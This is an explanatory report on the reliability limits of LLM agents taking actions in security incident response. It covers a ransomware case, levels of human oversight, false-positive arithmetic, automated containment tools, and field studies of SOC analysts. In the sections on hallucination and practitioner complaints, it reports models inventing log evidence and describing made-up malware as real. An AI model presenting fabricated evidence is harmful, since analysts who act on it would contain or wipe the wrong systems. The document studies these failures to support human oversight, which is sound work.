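# Reliability limits of large language models that take actions in security incident response

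## Incident response and the tools that act in it

Incident response is the work of containing, investigating, removing and recovering from an attack on computer systems. In larger organisations, this work usually falls to a security operations centre (SOC), the team that also monitors the organisation's systems and judges alerts. SOCs have long let some software, such as spam filters, act without human approval. Large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots, are a more recent addition. An LLM can read an alert and propose a response, and it can also carry out the response if it is connected to the necessary systems. Whether a SOC should let it do so unchecked depends a good deal on what each step of the response involves and how much harm a mistake at that step would cause.

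### From event to incident

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an event as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets, such as a login attempt or a software update. It defines an incident more narrowly, as an occurrence that actually or imminently jeopardises, without lawful authority, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems, or that violates or threatens to violate the law or security policy. Most of what a security operations centre (SOC) sees is events, and much of its work is finding the few incidents among them.

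NIST's previous guide, from 2012, divided incident response into four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Nelson and colleagues map these onto six broader functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself, and lessons feed back throughout instead of only at the end. They explain the change by noting that incidents in 2012 were fairly rare and teams usually finished with one in a day or two, whereas recovery now often takes weeks or months. *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2025) cites a study that put the average time to respond and recover at 73 days.

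### One alert on its way to an analyst

The same paper works through an example of ransomware, malicious software that encrypts files and demands payment for the key. A switch connects two subnetworks, A and B, to each other and to the internet. All the servers run Windows XP SP2, an obsolete operating system. Snort, a program that inspects network traffic for known signs of attack, has produced four alerts. Three report oddities that do not necessarily indicate an attack, such as a web message without a stated length. The fourth reports that traffic from the server at 147.32.84.165 to an outside address, 222.88.205.195, matches a signature for CryptoDefense, ransomware that appeared in February 2014.

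That outgoing connection only partly indicates how far the attack has progressed. CryptoDefense first contacts its operators' server and sends a profile of the infected machine, then begins to encrypt only after a reply arrives, according to SecurityWeek's report on an analysis by the security company Symantec. The alert could therefore come before the first file is lost or well into the encryption, and Hammar and colleagues' incident summary is consistent with either.

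In a SOC, an alert like this normally passes through a security information and event management (SIEM) platform. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) defines a SIEM as software that collects, centralises and analyses log data from across a network. It compares the logs with a baseline of normal activity, applies rules and filters, and raises alerts about what stands out. Many organisations complement it with endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which records what programs do on individual machines and can block them. Snort detects only that the server has contacted a suspicious address, while EDR software on the server could show whether a program is rewriting documents.

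Attack detection can produce false positives, which treat harmless activity as an attack, and false negatives, which treat an attack as harmless. The Australian Cyber Security Centre considers too many false positives the more common problem, because security teams tend to collect too much data, and analysts who see too many false alerts start to miss real ones. A true alert also achieves nothing if nobody acts on it. *Cryptodefense infection, some lessons learned* (Hofman, 2014) describes a real infection in which the antivirus product missed the ransomware but found other malware on the machine at around the time the encryption started, and neither the user nor the IT staff responded.

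The analyst's first task is alert triage, which means deciding whether the alert is a real attack and how urgent it is. Nelson and colleagues suggest prioritising incidents by factors such as how critical the affected machine is, how far the attack has progressed and how easily the organisation could recover. They advise against handling incidents in order of arrival.

### Six steps, and why their order matters

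Hammar and colleagues divide recovery into six stages and treat an incident as over when all six are complete. Their reference answer for the CryptoDefense case has six actions, which correspond to the stages.

| Step | Stage | Action in the CryptoDefense case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Containment | Unplug the network cable of 147.32.84.165 and block all outbound traffic to 222.88.205.195 |
| 2 | Assessment | Search the traffic of both subnetworks for other machines contacting that address |
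| 3 | Preservation | Make a complete bit-for-bit copy (a forensic image) of the server's hard drive |
| 4 | Eviction | Wipe the drive; take any other infected machines offline and wipe them too |
| 5 | Hardening | Upgrade all servers to an operating system that still receives security patches |
| 6 | Restoration | Restore the data from a trusted backup, reconnect the server and monitor it closely |

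Containment comes first because the damage grows with time. In the infection that Hofman handled, encryption took a few hours and also reached Dropbox folders and network shares. He judged that fewer files would have been affected if someone had disconnected the machine from the network when the infection was noticed. Hammar and colleagues warn that a delay of just a few minutes may be enough for ransomware to encrypt systems or spread. Strains differ in speed, so the time a person has to think can range from minutes to hours. Unplugging the network cable protects shared folders but does not by itself stop a program that is already encrypting the local disk.

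Responders have to image an infected drive before wiping it, because a wiped drive can no longer show how the ransomware got in or what it touched. Nelson and colleagues accept that most malware incidents will not lead to prosecution and may not need formal evidence handling, but a better reason to image first is that the drive may hold the means of recovering files. SecurityWeek reported Symantec's finding that a programming mistake in the CryptoDefense ransomware left the decryption key on the infected computer. Hofman notes that victims of versions from before April 2014 may still have that key. In his case, backups restored the files on the servers, but files on the local machines had no backup and were essentially lost. Wiping a machine like that before imaging it would destroy the last means of getting the files back.

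Steps 2 and 6 have similar dependencies. If the search for other victims is superficial, the attack can continue indefinitely on machines that nobody is watching, and restoring a backup that already contains the malware reintroduces it. Nelson and colleagues therefore recommend checking backups for signs of compromise before restoring them.

The order can vary by incident. In a denial-of-service attack, which floods a service with traffic, a single filter can both contain the attack and remove the attacker's access. Some teams postpone containment to watch an intruder and gather evidence. Nelson and colleagues call this strategy dangerous and advise discussing it with the legal department first.

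The steps also differ in how easily a team can undo them. Someone can plug a cable back in within minutes, although the server's services are down until then. The team can recover a wiped drive only as fully as the image or backup allows.

### Playbooks and orchestration software

Few teams work out such a sequence from scratch during an attack. Most rely on playbooks, which are predefined sequences of response steps, each for one type of incident. People can carry out a playbook themselves, or a security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) platform can run it automatically when a specified event occurs. The Australian Cyber Security Centre lists quarantining a system, blocking network traffic and revoking credentials among the actions a SOAR platform can take. In the CryptoDefense case, a playbook could cut off the server as soon as the Snort alert arrived.

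The Australian guidance on security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) warns that a badly configured platform may mistake normal user or system behaviour for an incident, isolate it and disrupt services. It considers SOAR unsuitable for organisations without an experienced security team. Nelson and colleagues are somewhat more encouraging, and suggest that organisations consider letting security tools perform some containment automatically, such as moving a compromised machine to an isolated network, provided staff can also choose containment actions manually.

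Much of the interest in LLMs comes from a different weakness of playbooks. Experts have to write and update the playbooks, and Hammar and colleagues object that the steps are often too vague to execute directly. A generic ransomware playbook may include an instruction to isolate affected hosts, but it cannot include the address of the server in a particular alert or the fact that every server on the network runs an obsolete operating system. An LLM can take both details from the logs and the system description.

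### How an LLM agent turns text into action

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens x₁, …, xₙ, it computes a probability for every possible next token, p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ). Software samples one token from this distribution, appends it to the sequence and feeds the sequence back in. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end of the output. In Hammar and colleagues' system, the input (the prompt) consists of the incident logs and an instruction to generate a response action, and the output describes that action.

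A model's output depends largely on the information in its prompt. Hammar and colleagues give the example of a model whose training data ends in 2020 being used to respond to a vulnerability from 2021. With only the logs in its prompt, the model proposes isolating the host. When software first retrieves information about the vulnerability and adds it to the prompt, the model proposes mitigations specific to it.

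So far nothing has happened on the network, because the output is only text. An LLM agent is an LLM connected to tools, so that its text output can run queries or change systems. Vinay (2025), in *The Evolution of Agentic AI in Cybersecurity*, describes the usual arrangement as a loop in which the model selects an action, calls a tool, receives the result and updates its plan. Applied to the running example, the loop might go as follows:

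1. Software places the Snort alerts, the description of the network and a list of available tools in the prompt.
2. The model writes a tool call: the name of a tool that isolates machines, followed by the address 147.32.84.165.
3. An ordinary program reads the call, checks its format and sends the corresponding instruction to the switch or the EDR software.
4. The program adds the result to the prompt as text, and the model writes its next call, perhaps a search for other machines that have contacted 222.88.205.195.

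The model acts only through the program in the third step, so that program's design limits what the model's text can do. Some agents write free-form commands, which the program passes to a computer's command line. Others can only fill in a schema, a fixed form that lists the permitted tools and the type of value each accepts. Vinay credits schemas with preventing arbitrary commands and recording every call, but adds that a correctly formed call can still rest on a misreading of the evidence. For example, a request to isolate a healthy server has the same form as a request to isolate the infected one.

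A conventional machine-learning tool, such as a malware detector, is a classifier. It takes a file or a message and returns a score or a label from a fixed set. Separate software then compares the score with a threshold and performs an action that someone chose in advance. The classifier can misjudge the file, but it cannot produce a new action or direct the action at another machine. An LLM agent composes the action itself, including the command, its target and its place in the sequence, and each of these can be wrong even when the agent has judged the alert correctly. Hammar and colleagues place no restriction on the form of a response action in their system, so it may be a single command or a compound procedure. By contrast, CAGE-2, a standard simulation for testing automated response, is limited to around 20 attacker actions and defensive countermeasures.

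### Hallucination

Hallucination is plausible model output that is false or unsupported by the evidence given. In the CryptoDefense case, a statement that a second server had contacted 222.88.205.195 would be a hallucination if no log recorded the connection. Hammar and colleagues also apply the term to proposed actions that look plausible but are incorrect or unrelated to the incident, and they define it formally by whether an action brings recovery closer.

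When a model picks the wrong one of two reasonable explanations for an ambiguous log, it is making a mistake that an analyst might also make, not hallucinating. Hallucinations pose a different problem because a fluent sentence about an invented connection reads just like one about a real connection, and only a check against the logs can tell them apart. Vinay cites research suggesting that some hallucination is intrinsic to models that generalise from their training data. If so, better models may hallucinate less often, but a SOC should not plan on the rate reaching zero.

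### Four degrees of authority

The harm from an error depends partly on how much authority the system has. Disconnecting the infected server, the first step in the example, can illustrate four degrees of authority.

An advisory system only produces text for a person to read. For example, the model recommends taking 147.32.84.165 off the network, and an analyst who agrees disconnects it by hand. Hammar and colleagues designed their system for this role. They recommend human validation before execution in most cases, because their method reduces hallucination but does not eliminate it.

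With approval before action, often called "human in the loop", the agent prepares the exact command, and a person must accept it before it runs. The analyst doesn't have to type the command but still has to judge it, and the server stays connected while the request waits.

Under supervision with veto, or "human on the loop", the agent disconnects the server without waiting for approval and informs an analyst, who can stop or reverse the action. The veto protects the organisation only if the analyst looks in time and the action is reversible, meaning that someone can undo its effects quickly and completely. Vetoing a disconnection an hour later still helps, but a veto can do very little once the agent has finished wiping a server.

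A system that acts alone disconnects the server with no one able to intervene, although someone may read the record afterwards. Antivirus software that quarantines a file on detection commonly works this way.

A SOC can give a system different degrees of autonomy for different actions. It could let an agent search traffic on its own, since a search changes nothing on the network, let it disconnect an office computer unless a person vetoes the action, and require approval before it wipes a drive. Organisations already divide authority among people in a similar way. Nelson and colleagues note that most incident response policies specify which roles may confiscate, disconnect or shut down equipment, and that the decision to shut down or rebuild a critical service may rest with the organisation's leadership. They also say contracts with outside security providers should define the provider's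 authority to act, including any limits on decisions such as immediately deactivating a service to contain an incident.

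## Why spam filters, sandboxes and automatic containment may act alone

A SOC that requires an analyst to approve an LLM's actions will usually also run a mail filter that blocks messages without approval, even though the filter makes mistakes too. Accuracy alone does not explain the difference, although conventional tools are very accurate at some tasks. The same error rates can produce almost no false alarms in one setting and mostly false alarms in another, and an accurate tool can still do great damage if it makes the same mistake on every computer at once.

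### From a score to a quarantined message

A spam filter scores each message on its sender's reputation, wording, links and attachments, and on whether it came from the domain it claims. Messages that score below the threshold go to the inbox, and the rest go to quarantine, a separate store from which the recipient or an administrator can release them.

Administrators can usually adjust the threshold. Raising it blocks less legitimate mail but lets more spam through, and lowering it does the reverse. No setting removes both kinds of error as long as some good messages score worse than some bad ones, and attackers try to make their messages score well. *VBSpam email security comparative review* (Răileanu and Luca, 2026) describes a phishing message that an attacker sent through Jira, Atlassian's widely used ticketing service. The message passed the authentication check because the email really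 came from Atlassian, and the fraudulent text was inside an otherwise normal ticket notification.

Requiring approval before the filter blocks anything would not help with an email like that, because an approver would see only the messages the filter had selected for blocking. Approval can therefore prevent false positives but not false negatives, so whether it justifies a person's time depends on how frequent or harmful the filter's false positives are.

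### Running the file to see what it does

A sandbox opens an attachment or download on an isolated virtual computer and records what the file does, such as which addresses it contacts, which settings it changes and whether it starts rewriting documents. If the file behaves like malware, the sandbox blocks it; otherwise, the sandbox releases it. Some organisations hold the file until the analysis finishes, which delays delivery by a few minutes. Others deliver it immediately and withdraw it later if necessary.

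Sandboxes miss some malware because the malicious behaviour does not occur during analysis. CryptoDefense, for example, encrypts files only after its operators' server replies, so a sandbox with no internet connection would record an attempted connection but no encryption. In another attack that Răileanu and Luca describe, an email about a salary adjustment carried a Word document with no malicious code. The document linked to a web page, which supplied an archive that installed the malware ValleyRAT. A sandbox that opened the document without following the link would probably have released it.

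Organisations tolerate these tools acting alone partly because a filter or sandbox can do only two or three things to a message or file, so its possible mistakes are known in advance. Because the possible outputs are fixed, testers can also run the tool on a large set of items already labelled good or bad, count the errors, and expect roughly the same rate on similar items later. If there are too many errors of one kind, an administrator can adjust the threshold. A wrong decision typically delays one message to one person, and releasing it takes a moment.

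The last of these is somewhat weaker than it looks, because someone has to notice that a message is missing before they can release it. A recipient who was not expecting a job offer will not search the quarantine for one.

### Why rare attacks change the arithmetic

The share of a tool's blocks or alarms that are correct is called its precision. It depends on the base rate *b* (the proportion of items that are malicious or unwanted), the detection rate *r* (the proportion of those that the tool catches) and the false-positive rate *f* (the proportion of harmless items that it flags):

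precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

The table applies this formula to two cases. The inputs are illustrative and do not come from any test.

| | Mail filter | Attack detector |
|---|---|---|
| Items examined | 1,000,000 emails | 1,000,000 events |
| Malicious or unwanted | 450,000 (45%) | 100 (0.01%) |
| Of these, caught | 449,550 (99.9%) | 99 (99%) |
| Harmless | 550,000 | 999,900 |
| Of these, wrongly flagged | 275 (0.05%) | about 1,000 (0.1%) |
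| Precision | 99.94% | 9% |

The detector misses one attack in a hundred and wrongly flags one harmless event in a thousand, yet about ten of every eleven alarms are false, mostly because there are nearly 10,000 harmless events for every attack. Even with the mail filter's slightly better error rates, only about 17% of the detector's alarms would be real attacks. An analyst can look at a false alarm and dismiss it, but a system that isolated a machine at every alarm would interrupt legitimate work about 1,000 times to stop 99 attacks.

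For 99% of its alarms to be real, the detector could raise at most one false alarm per million events, a thousand times fewer than in the table. Combining checks is one way to achieve this. Suppose a second detector with the same error rates examines only the events the first one flagged. It would confirm 98 of the 99 attacks and about one of the 1,000 false alarms, so about 99% of the confirmed alarms would be real. This calculation assumes that the two detectors make mistakes independently. In practice they often won't, since an administrator's unusual but legitimate script may look suspicious to both.

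### What independent tests find

The best current figures for mail filters come from Virus Bulletin, a company that tests security products. Răileanu and Luca ran its latest public test for 16 days in May 2026, sending each product 97,781 spam messages, 1,177 legitimate messages and 53 newsletters. Nine of the ten full email security products caught between 99.385% and 99.988% of the spam and blocked none of the legitimate messages, although one of them, Zoho Mail, blocked two newsletters. The tenth, Rspamd Premium, caught 92.96% of the spam and blocked two legitimate messages (0.17%). Rspamd, the open-source version, caught 68.0% of the spam and blocked 39 legitimate messages (3.31%).

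Zero errors in 1,177 messages rules out, with 95% confidence, only false-positive rates above about 0.25%. A filter that wrongly blocked 0.05% of legitimate mail, as in the table above, would have a better than even chance of passing this test without a single false positive. The uncertainty has little effect on the filter's precision because so much mail is spam. Even at a false-positive rate of 0.25%, precision in the illustrative case would still be 99.7%. The uncertainty matters more to the people whose mail goes missing, since at that rate the filter would block about 1,400 legitimate messages instead of 275.

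False positive rates also vary between tests. Coro Email Security blocked 0.38% of legitimate mail in the December 2025 edition of Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam email security comparative review* and none in the May 2026 edition.

Mail systems can withdraw messages after delivery, so some malicious messages that a filter misses do not stay in the inbox. Microsoft (2026) reports that, in mailboxes that also used another vendor's filter, its Defender product accounted for an average of 96% of malicious messages removed after delivery between February and April 2026. This self-reported figure is a share of removals, so it does not show how many malicious messages stayed in the inbox. Microsoft also gives no false-positive rate for these removals.

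Nearly every file on an office computer is harmless, so the base rate of threats is much lower than in email. Endpoint protection, the antivirus and related software on individual computers, therefore needs a far lower false positive rate than a mail filter does. It seems to achieve this on ordinary files. In March and April 2026, the German institute AV-TEST tested 16 business products on nearly 25,000 malware samples and nearly 1.5 million harmless files (Selinger, *16 security solutions for Windows 11 clients in companies*, 2026). Seven products detected every sample. Several products wrongly flagged a single harmless file, a rate of less than one in a million. In July and August, 15 of 16 products received full marks in the category that includes false alarms (AV-TEST, *The best Windows antivirus software for business users*, 2026).

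These results depend a good deal on which harmless files are tested. *Business Security Test March-April 2026* (2026), from the Austrian testing institute AV-Comparatives, also covers 16 products. The products stopped 95.5% to 100% of 200 live attacks, such as malicious web addresses, and 96.0% to 100% of 1,000 malware samples. None raised a false alarm on common business software, but three (Elastic, ManageEngine and Trellix) each raised 31 to 65 on uncommon and non-business software. AV-Comparatives advises organisations that write their own software to take these false alarms into account. Its *Independent Testing Shows Which Business Security Products Actually Hold Up* (2026) extends the live-attack test to 400 cases, up to June. The best protection rate was 99.8%, and again no product flagged common business software.

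A security product's settings affect both its protection and its false alarms. AV-Comparatives' *False Alarm Test* (2026) calls a high malware score "effortless" if the vendor accepts enough false positives. AV-Comparatives therefore requires vendors to keep the same configuration throughout its business tests, so that they can't choose strict settings for the protection test and lenient ones for the speed test. With its malware threshold set to "aggressive", Elastic's product stopped every live attack and every malware sample in March and April, but it was also one of the three products with the most false alarms on uncommon software. An organisation that runs the same product with different settings should expect different results.

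### A system that contains attacks by itself

Microsoft's automatic attack disruption, part of its Defender security suite, cuts off computers and employees' accounts without approval, which is a bigger step than blocking a file. According to Microsoft, Defender first combines signals from computers, user accounts, email and cloud applications into one incident. It then identifies the machines and accounts the attacker is using, and contains them if its confidence is high enough. A single suspicious event is not enough to trigger this. In the CryptoDefense case, the Snort alert about an outgoing connection would presumably not be enough on its own, but it might be if combined with signs of mass file encryption and a stolen password.

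The main actions are:

- **Contain a device:** block communication to and from a suspicious machine.
- **Isolate a device:** cut a compromised machine off from the network, except for the security services that staff need to investigate it. Microsoft still labels this action a preview.
- **Disable a user:** suspend a compromised account.
- **Contain a user:** leave the account active but restrict its use on computers that Defender protects.

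All of these actions restrict communication or access, and none deletes data. According to Microsoft's instructions, staff can release a device or re-enable an account from the same console that lists the automatic actions. Microsoft also says that isolation lasts for a limited time and currently applies only to workstations that run Defender, so it would not disconnect the infected server in the CryptoDefense example.

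Customers can also exempt particular users, device groups and network addresses from automated responses, as Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* explains. For each device group, an administrator can choose full automation, one of several levels that require approval for some or all changes to files, or no automated response. Microsoft advises against exclusions because they weaken protection. Customers must file a support request to opt out of attack disruption altogether.

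Microsoft says that it keeps the precision of containment actions at 99% or higher, based on data from real customers. It runs new detectors in audit mode before a broad release, and then deploys them gradually. These checks serve roughly the same purpose as a labelled test set for a mail filter, except that the company selling the product does the labelling. Taken at face value, the 99% figure allows up to ten wrongful containments in every thousand, but it doesn't measure how many attacks the system misses. Sasha Slankamenac, an architect at the firm Dariel, told IT-Online that management might tolerate a similar error rate, with one or two percent of an AI agent's immediate actions being false positives.

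The argument for accepting such errors is speed. Microsoft describes an attack on QNET, a direct-selling company, in which a user opened a malicious file and a legitimate Windows tool then fetched more malware. Defender took 102 seconds from its first detection to decide on isolation and another 26 seconds to complete it, and Microsoft observed no further malicious activity. To respond as quickly, a person would have had to see the alert, understand it and approve the action within about two minutes. This is a vendor's account of one success, however, and it can't show what an analyst would have achieved in the same case.

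### Two failures of conventional automation

On 21 April 2010 the antivirus company McAfee released a routine update to the signatures its software used to recognise malware. US-CERT's *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010), a US government alert, warned that the update misidentified svchost.exe, a valid system file, as malicious on computers running Windows XP Service Pack 3. The mistake was somewhat understandable, since malware often injects itself into this process (Krebs on Security, 2010). McAfee's software then quarantined svchost.exe. Windows needs the file in order to work, so computers began restarting in a loop and some could crash, according to Microsoft (2010).

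This was a wrong verdict followed by a standard action that staff could in principle reverse. Administrators could install a corrective file and then restore svchost.exe from quarantine, according to Microsoft's *McAfee false positive detection of w32/wecorl.a when using 5958 DAT file*. That is easy on one working computer, but it was hard here because many computers were broken at once. DShield's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* notes that the affected machines had lost their network connection, so the central management software, which appeared to have spread the bad update faster, could not undo it.

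The episode also shows a limit of false-positive rates, which count every file equally. One mistake in 1.5 million files would be an excellent test result, whether the file was an obscure game or one that every Windows computer needs. AV-Comparatives partly addresses this with a separate check on common business software. It also cautions that a detection rule that misjudges only a few rare files today could cause a major failure later if the vendor does not correct it.

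The failure of CrowdStrike's software in July 2024 had a different cause. CrowdStrike's endpoint protection runs partly inside the core of Windows, where an error can crash the whole computer. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, the company released a content update to gather data on possible new attack techniques, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). About 8.5 million Windows devices crashed, which Microsoft put at under 1% of all Windows machines. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports major disruption at hospitals and airlines.

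CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in the number of input values, not to a detector judging something malicious. The definition behind the new detection rules specified 21 input values, but the program on each computer supplied only 20. Earlier rules had accepted anything in the 21st position, so neither testing nor several previous releases exposed the error. One of the rules released on 19 July required a specific value there, and the program read past the end of its data and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's software for validating such updates missed the error because it was also written for 21 values.

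CrowdStrike stresses that these rules are separate from the AI models its product uses for detection. No test of verdicts, however large, could have predicted the crash. CrowdStrike has since added checks on the number of inputs, given customers more control over when updates arrive, and begun releasing rules in stages, starting with a small group of machines. By 29 July, the number of its Windows installations online was back to about 99% of the level before the update.

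In both failures, the same error reached a very large number of machines almost simultaneously. The usual argument for letting these tools act alone depends on errors being scattered, such as a lost message or a blocked program, and on the people affected still having working computers to fix them with. A central update can break both conditions. Releasing updates in stages limits the damage even when nobody has foreseen the fault.

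### Reliable, or wrong in manageable ways

Organisations must have reasons besides reliability for letting these tools act. Microsoft claims at least 99% precision for its containment actions, but it limits how long isolation lasts, restricts it to workstations and lets staff reverse every action, evidently because it expects some of the actions to be wrong.

A filter that acts alone also needs a low error rate, even if each error is minor and reversible. At its measured error rates, Rspamd would have a precision of 94% on the illustrative mix of one million emails, but it would quarantine about 18,000 legitimate messages. Each is easy to release, but few organisations would want to release that many. Virus Bulletin's scoring penalises false positives by subtracting five times their rate from the spam catch rate. Products need a score of at least 98 for certification, and Rspamd scored 51.6.

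Familiarity is probably another reason these tools may act alone, though its effect is harder to measure. Administrators have dealt with quarantined mail and false virus alarms for decades, and they know where to find them. In AV-Comparatives' March 2026 test, neither CrowdStrike's product, which CrowdStrike had configured to its "Extra Aggressive" setting, nor a Trellix product that still runs the old McAfee engine raised a false alarm on common business software. But experience with one kind of error is a poor guide to another. Customers could not have predicted from CrowdStrike's record of correct verdicts a crash that did not involve a verdict.

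Limits on what a tool can do, and on how far one error can spread, seem to do more to justify trusting it to act alone than low error rates do. Low error rates are still necessary, particularly where attacks are rare, but they only cover the kinds of mistakes that someone thought to count. A tool with these limits can still contain a language model. Microsoft lists small language models among the components of attack disruption, alongside decision trees and other conventional classifiers. Whatever they contribute, the system can only choose from a short list of containment actions. An LLM agent that writes its own commands has no such list, which makes it much harder to build a test set that covers what the agent might do.

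## What security teams let language models do, and why

Security teams that use LLMs mostly have them explain things, such as unfamiliar commands, and draft text, such as reports. They rarely let a model change anything on the network. Usage logs, interviews and forum posts all suggest this, although none of them measures the share of teams that let a model act. The reasons practitioners give for holding back are only partly about the models.

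### Explaining commands and drafting reports

The most detailed record of everyday use is *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025). It analyses 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at eSentire, a company that monitors other organisations' networks, sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. In 31% of the queries, analysts wanted help understanding, analysing or writing a command, and they typically pasted it in and asked what it did. In another 22% they asked the model to write or edit text, and 11% concerned scripts and other code. One analyst sent about 600 of the queries, but the two most common tasks stayed the same when the researchers excluded that person.

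Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts used the model to make sense of evidence and kept high-stakes decisions for themselves. In its summary of the research, *AI cybersecurity study*, Australia's national science agency CSIRO likewise emphasises that analysts preferred to get evidence and context for their own decisions. But GPT-4 had no access to the internet or to eSentire's internal systems, so it could not have isolated a machine even if asked. The logs are therefore good evidence of which tasks analysts find an LLM useful for, but they only weakly support the claim that analysts would refuse to delegate more. They also come from one company, and *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a review of the field, describes the study as a preprint that has not yet been replicated.

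Practitioners who could connect a model to their own systems make a similar distinction. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026, including analysts, engineers, managers and red teamers (who attack an organisation's systems to test its defences). Each participant listed possible uses of LLMs and placed them on a grid by impact and feasibility. Participants rated writing incident reports high on both. They considered incident analysis important but not yet feasible, and a majority clearly preferred assistance to automation for triage.

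One analyst's team built an LLM application to examine more than 300 emails that had got past its spam filters, and the analyst was pleasantly surprised by the results. The conventional filters still handle most of the mail, and the LLM looks only at what they missed.

Everyone in the study had used LLMs and had volunteered to talk about them, so the participants were probably more favourable to LLMs than security staff in general. That makes their caution somewhat more informative. But the interviewers asked them to argue against their own designs and then presented five known risks of LLMs, which may have made them sound more worried than they were.

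### How much authority teams grant

*Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 892 posts that practitioners wrote without prompting from researchers. The posts date from December 2022 to September 2025, and nearly all come from Reddit's largest cybersecurity forum. Of these, 139 described uses in triage and incident response. Most commonly, the model correlated evidence and suggested explanations while the analyst made every decision. Less often, it triaged an alert and proposed a response for a person to approve. Only five posts described an LLM pipeline that handled whole classes of routine tasks with minimal human involvement, and only some of those pipelines took containment actions.

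The researchers also sorted the opinions in the posts by topic:

| Topic | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 174 | 97 |
| Efficiency | 54 | 10 |
| Reliability | 3 | 55 |
| Security and privacy | 6 | 46 |
| Autonomy | 6 | 41 |
| Cost | 5 | 30 |

People seem to bring up reliability mainly when something has gone wrong, so the third row does not mean that 95% of practitioners find LLMs unreliable. Nath and colleagues put some praise for accuracy under capabilities instead, where they discuss 18 posts that credit LLM tools with removing false positives. They also could not verify anyone's job, and they note that Reddit users tend to be keener on new technology than practitioners in general. The posts are at least a year old, and many of the models behind the complaints have since been replaced.

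Among posts that said whether the writer was using, evaluating or avoiding LLM tools, the share reporting active use rose from 27% (7 of 26) between November 2023 and September 2024 to 58% (181 of 312) over the next eleven months. Much of this use gave the models little authority to act. Of the posts about active use, 28% were about scripts and queries and 26% were about reports, compared with 18% about triage and incident response.

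*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026), a more recent field study, shows what analysts do with advice from an agent that can investigate but not act. The study covers 14 months in a university's SOC, where two of the researchers worked as analysts and built the agent. The agent reads a ticket, queries logs and reputation services, and drafts a report with a verdict and a recommendation. It can call only read-only functions, so a bad run wastes an investigation but cannot disrupt a system. Six experienced analysts used it on 108 tickets between late April and the end of July 2026. For most of that time, it ran on GLM-4.7-Flash, a model small enough for the SOC's own hardware.

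The analysts kept some or all of the agent's text on 98 tickets (91%), its verdict on 72 (67%) and its recommendation on 74 (69%). The last figure overstates how good the advice was, because on 38 tickets the agent had found nothing wrong and recommended nothing, so the analyst had nothing to reject. On the 70 tickets where its verdict was "uncertain" or "malicious", analysts kept the recommendation 36 times and changed it to no action 34 times. They never added an action that the agent had not suggested.

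These decisions are not an independent measure of accuracy, because the analysts had read the agent's reasoning before they decided, and three of them handled 100 of the 108 tickets. In at least two cases they dropped the recommendation only because someone had already acted on it. Still, if the agent had been able to act on its own recommendations, it would have taken a step the analysts did not want or no longer needed in nearly half of the cases it flagged as suspicious, even though the same analysts filed most of its evidence under their own names.

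### Unpredictable output

Because an LLM samples its output, the same alert can lead to different answers on different runs. Some practitioners think this rules LLMs out for certain tasks. "You cannot roll the dice when generating alarms," a red teamer told Thurner and colleagues.

Wrong answers seem to bother practitioners more than inconsistent ones. Nath and colleagues found 25 posts about hallucination and four about non-determinism. One poster made up a malware name, and the model described the malware as if it existed. Others complained that models invent evidence for wrong conclusions. This priority seems right, because setting the software to pick the most probable token every time removes much of the variation but doesn't make a model that repeats the same wrong answer any safer to delegate to.

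This objection concerns the model more than the organisation, and better models are more likely to weaken it than the other objections. The complaints on Reddit can't show how much it has already weakened.

### The difficulty of testing

Security teams have no labelled test set, like those used for mail filters, to show how an LLM would behave in their own network. One chief information security officer told Thurner and colleagues that a security operations centre has no safe environment for such an experiment and no second chance to fix a mistake.

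Some participants went further, arguing that LLMs will always fail against sophisticated attackers because those attackers' tools don't appear in any training data. That is probably too strong, since an unfamiliar tool may still do familiar things, such as copying passwords or contacting an outside server. But tests built from past incidents don't show how an LLM would handle new attack tools, and the same limit applies to conventional security tools.

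Part of the difficulty comes from the model's open-ended output, and the rest comes from the organisation. One interview participant said that SOCs lack the data to train a model on their own environment, and another said that they lack the machine-learning expertise. Without labelled past cases and people who can evaluate a model, a SOC also can't easily test one well. One Reddit poster described an organisation where the CISO was unsure what risks generative AI posed and the chief risk officer didn't know where to put them on the risk matrix.

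The complaint is also older than LLMs. Thurner and colleagues cite earlier studies in which practitioners gave inadequate testing as a reason for not adopting machine-learning tools.

### Missing knowledge of the organisation

An LLM has a lot of general information about attacks but very little about any particular network. A SOC manager in the interviews described a model that kept flagging the nightly backups as suspicious. Large encrypted transfers at night look like data theft, and the model had no information about the backup schedule.

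The university agent had the same problem. It gave an "uncertain" verdict on 40 tickets, and analysts closed 26 of those as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 came from a single detection rule that looks for Cloudflare tunnels, a service that can make a program on a private computer reachable from the internet. A tunnel might well justify an investigation at a bank, but it is ordinary at a university where students run their own devices. According to Banstola and colleagues, the analysts knew this, but it wasn't recorded in any system the agent could query.

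About half of the interview participants blamed hallucinations on missing context of this kind rather than on the model. One engineer pointed to "the inability of the SOC to feed the LLM with the correct data". Another said many customers own security products that work badly together or that nobody has finished installing. If these participants are right, buying a better model would help less than connecting the existing one to the asset list and the backup schedule.

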